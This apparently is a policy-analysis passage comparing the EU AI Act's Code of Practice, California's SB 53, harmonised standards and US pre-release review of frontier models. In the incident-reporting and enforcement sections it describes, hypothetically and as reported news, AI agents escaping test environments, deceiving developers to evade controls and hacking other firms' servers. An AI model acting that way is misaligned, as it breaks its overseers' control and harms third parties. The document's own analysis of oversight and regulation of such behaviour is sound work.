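The Code's requirements can also change with company practice. Many of its measures have to be "appropriate", which can mean following best practice. The glossary defines best practice as what the providers of the most advanced models currently accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accepted the same test for deception as the best one, it could become best practice under the Code without anyone amending the text.

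Law probably influences company practice too. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Code generally requires a fresh report on a company's most capable models at least every six months. Anthropic later promised a Risk Report every three to six months, which fits these schedules. That may be a coincidence, but a company that already has to write such reports for officials can publish a version with little extra work.

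### What the law added

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it signed a pledge. The duty to publish a framework applies only if the developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example falls between the two thresholds, so the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, while California would exempt it.

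Deadlines for reporting incidents are also new. Under the Code, a company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. SB 53 gives companies fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident", but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

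The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. Suppose an AI agent escapes from its test environment and breaks into another company's servers, but nobody is hurt. If the EU rules apply, the Code gives the agent's developer five days to report the breach. California's SB 53 might not require a report, because it counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a catastrophe has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer would still have to report the escape if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

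The penalties differ even more. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, gives the EU maximum as 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could save €50 million by skipping a required risk assessment. The largest EU fine would be €600 million, so the developer would lose on average if the chance of that fine were above 50/600, or about 8%. A single Californian penalty wouldn't change the decision even if it were certain. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the EU's advantage over California is smaller than these figures suggest, but even a tenth of the maximum EU fine would exceed the developer's saving.

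The most unusual addition in California's SB 53 is a penalty for a large developer that fails to follow its own framework or makes a misleading statement about following it. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but a developer can still change them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore penalizes developers for secretly breaking a promise but adds little to deter them from openly dropping one. It also gives them a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

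SB 53's whistleblower protection may do more to improve checking. It forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. This raises q, the chance in the earlier model that someone notices an omission, because an employee may know about a skipped test that no outsider could detect.

### Who signed the Code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 full signatories in early August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta had not signed either.

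The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. In the earlier model, these benefits add to s, the company's private benefit from a safety feature. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, so Meta avoided only the Code's detailed method.

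The safety chapter also applies to fewer companies than accepted it. The experts in charge of it assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk, so many of the 21 signatories probably gave up little by accepting it. Mistral's signature could matter more. The company still had no safety framework in late 2025, despite promising one in Seoul, and the Code requires one if any of its models poses systemic risk.

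### Harmonised standards and the postponed duties

For high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, the EU relies on a different instrument, the harmonised standard. It works like this:

1. The law states a requirement in general terms, for example that the provider of a high-risk system must have a quality management system.
2. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that supplies the detail.
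3. The Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.
4. From then on, authorities presume that a company that follows the standard meets the matching requirement.

Under the presumption of conformity, a company that follows the relevant standard is presumed to comply with the law. A company may use another method, but must then show that it satisfies the law. Authorities can challenge a company that follows the standard, but they need evidence that it falls short. Anderljung and colleagues trace the approach to EU product safety law in the 1980s, which left standards to define phrases such as "sufficiently robust".

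The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. In October 2026 the Commission cited EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. A company that follows this standard can use it to show that it manages quality properly, but not that a person can effectively oversee its hiring software.

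The EU reversed the sequence that Schuett and colleagues described. The law came first, in July 2024, and the quality standard followed 27 months later. Most high-risk duties should have applied from August 2026, before companies had the standards they were supposed to rely on, so the EU amended the Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties for eight categories of use now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Duties for AI that is part of regulated products, such as machinery, start in August 2028. The requirements include human oversight, which MCP's confirmation step also addresses, so a norm that MCP recommended in 2024 won't bind most high-risk systems in the EU until 2027.

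In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU gained time without fixing what Raposo regards as excessive demands on high-risk systems. The delay does at least let companies read the standards before they have to comply, but it will achieve little if the remaining standards are late again.

The Commission has acknowledged that the process is slow. In October 2026 it proposed to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). If a standard isn't ready, the Commission could use "common specifications" instead. The proposal would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official bodies, under certain conditions. That could give company-developed formats such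 as Content Credentials a shorter route into EU law.

Writing standards faster could make the work even harder for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request in November for more openness from the standards bodies. Companies can send paid experts to years of technical meetings, while a consumer group may struggle to send anyone. Harmonised standards therefore raise some of the same worries about who writes the rules as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, although the Commission decides whether the finished text gets legal effect.

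### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not penalise them until 2 August 2026. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission can now demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, impose a fine, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as escalating from requests for documents, with fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

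The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its AI Office discusses problems with a company before using formal powers. These dialogues can fix an honest mistake quickly, but they are largely private, so other companies learn less from them than from a published decision.

A difficult case arose in July, before the powers began, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms. Some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covered the companies' internal tests. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies but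 could open formal investigations that month.

Investigations of large companies often take years, so four months without a fine doesn't show that the powers are weak. But the AI Office has few people. Soares reports that in July, 34 of its staff worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The experts behind the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole office, and even if all went to safety, the unit would have only 76 people.

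Political pressure could also lower the chance of a penalty. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use its AI powers confidently. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

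### Pre-release review in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but its government became involved in model releases in 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

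The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company can hardly treat early access as optional if the government can remove its best products from the market. Hassabis's proposal for a standards body, published in July, had the same 30-day limit for sharing a model before release, so this time a company may have borrowed from the government.

Anderljung and colleagues had discussed licences for the riskiest models in 2023, but in their version a developer would get one by meeting specified safety standards, much as a drug company has to test a medicine before selling it. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Secret criteria can stop a dangerous release, but they are a poor way to spread a safety norm. Anthropic's rivals can't adopt a safeguard they don't know the government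 wants, and the public can't tell whether a model returned because it had become safer or because officials had changed their minds.

### Company standards and regulation compared

| | Company standards | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | OpenAI announced support for MCP about four months after its launch | The EU's standard on quality management came 27 months after the AI Act |
| Coverage | 37.2% of the open-source MCP applications in one study waited for the user's approval | Meta didn't sign the EU Code but still has to obey the AI Act |
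| Depth | MCP covers connections between programs and only recommends that a person can refuse a tool call | The EU Code covers the security of model weights and which managers are responsible for risk |
| Checking | Anthropic's reviewers test every tool before they verify a server in its directory, but users can connect to servers outside it | The Commission can demand documents and access to a model |
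| Ease of revision | MCP had five versions in less than 21 months | In California, officials review three of SB 53's definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them |

Regulation can move quickly. The Commerce Department got two models withdrawn within days or weeks of the executive order, and California rewrote its labelling law within two months after it took effect. Laws are slow mainly when they need technical detail that nobody has written yet. Companies can supply that detail sooner, as they did with safety frameworks, if they have a reason to work on the problem.

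Regulation differs most in depth, because a regulator can ask about things that never appear in a message between two programs. The Code requires companies to tell the AI Office how they ran and scored each important test and what they did to draw out the model's full abilities, and to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Officials could then see whether a hacking score came from one attempt or ten, which readers of two companies' system cards often can't. The Code also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests, and forbids companies to delay outside researchers' findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

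The same text has generous exceptions. A company doesn't need an outside evaluator if it searches early and still finds nobody qualified, or if the model is about as safe as an earlier one. The public sees only summaries, without sensitive commercial information. SB 53 also allows redactions, for example to protect trade secrets, but a developer must explain them where possible and keep the unredacted version for five years.

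### Whether law freezes weak practice

Critics of early regulation worry that a law based on current company practice will make that practice permanent, even if it is poor. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to safety frameworks support this concern. If lawmakers treat a weak framework as sufficient, a company that does more gets no legal credit for it and may have higher costs than its rivals.

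Numbers in a law can also go out of date. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered only a handful of models when lawmakers adopted it. In 2025 the experts behind the safety chapter warned that it could cover hundreds within a few years, which would divide the AI Office's attention among many models far from the frontier. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or add a measure of capability.

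The Code's definition of best practice creates a further risk. If best practice is what the leading companies accept, they can keep the requirement low by all declining to improve. They could do this without a secret agreement, because each company would only have to notice that improving first could create a new duty for itself.

The main reply is that the Code often demands more than best practice. Companies must test their models with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", and the glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. If one company publishes a much better test for deception, its rivals may have to use something equally good, even if most of the industry would rather not. A company can also use a new method that works as well or better. The experts recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, while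 Fort gives five years as typical for international standards.

This reply is fairly convincing for the EU, provided the AI Office has enough specialists to recognise the state of the art. It is weaker for SB 53, which leaves most of a framework's content to the developer, though that also means the law can't freeze much.

Law can also preserve a practice that companies would otherwise abandon. Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause, but it was listed as a signatory of the Code, which commits it to continue developing or selling a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This promise is weaker than the one it dropped, because Anthropic sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. But if Anthropic withdrew from the Code, it would still have to show the Commission another way of meeting the AI Act's requirements.
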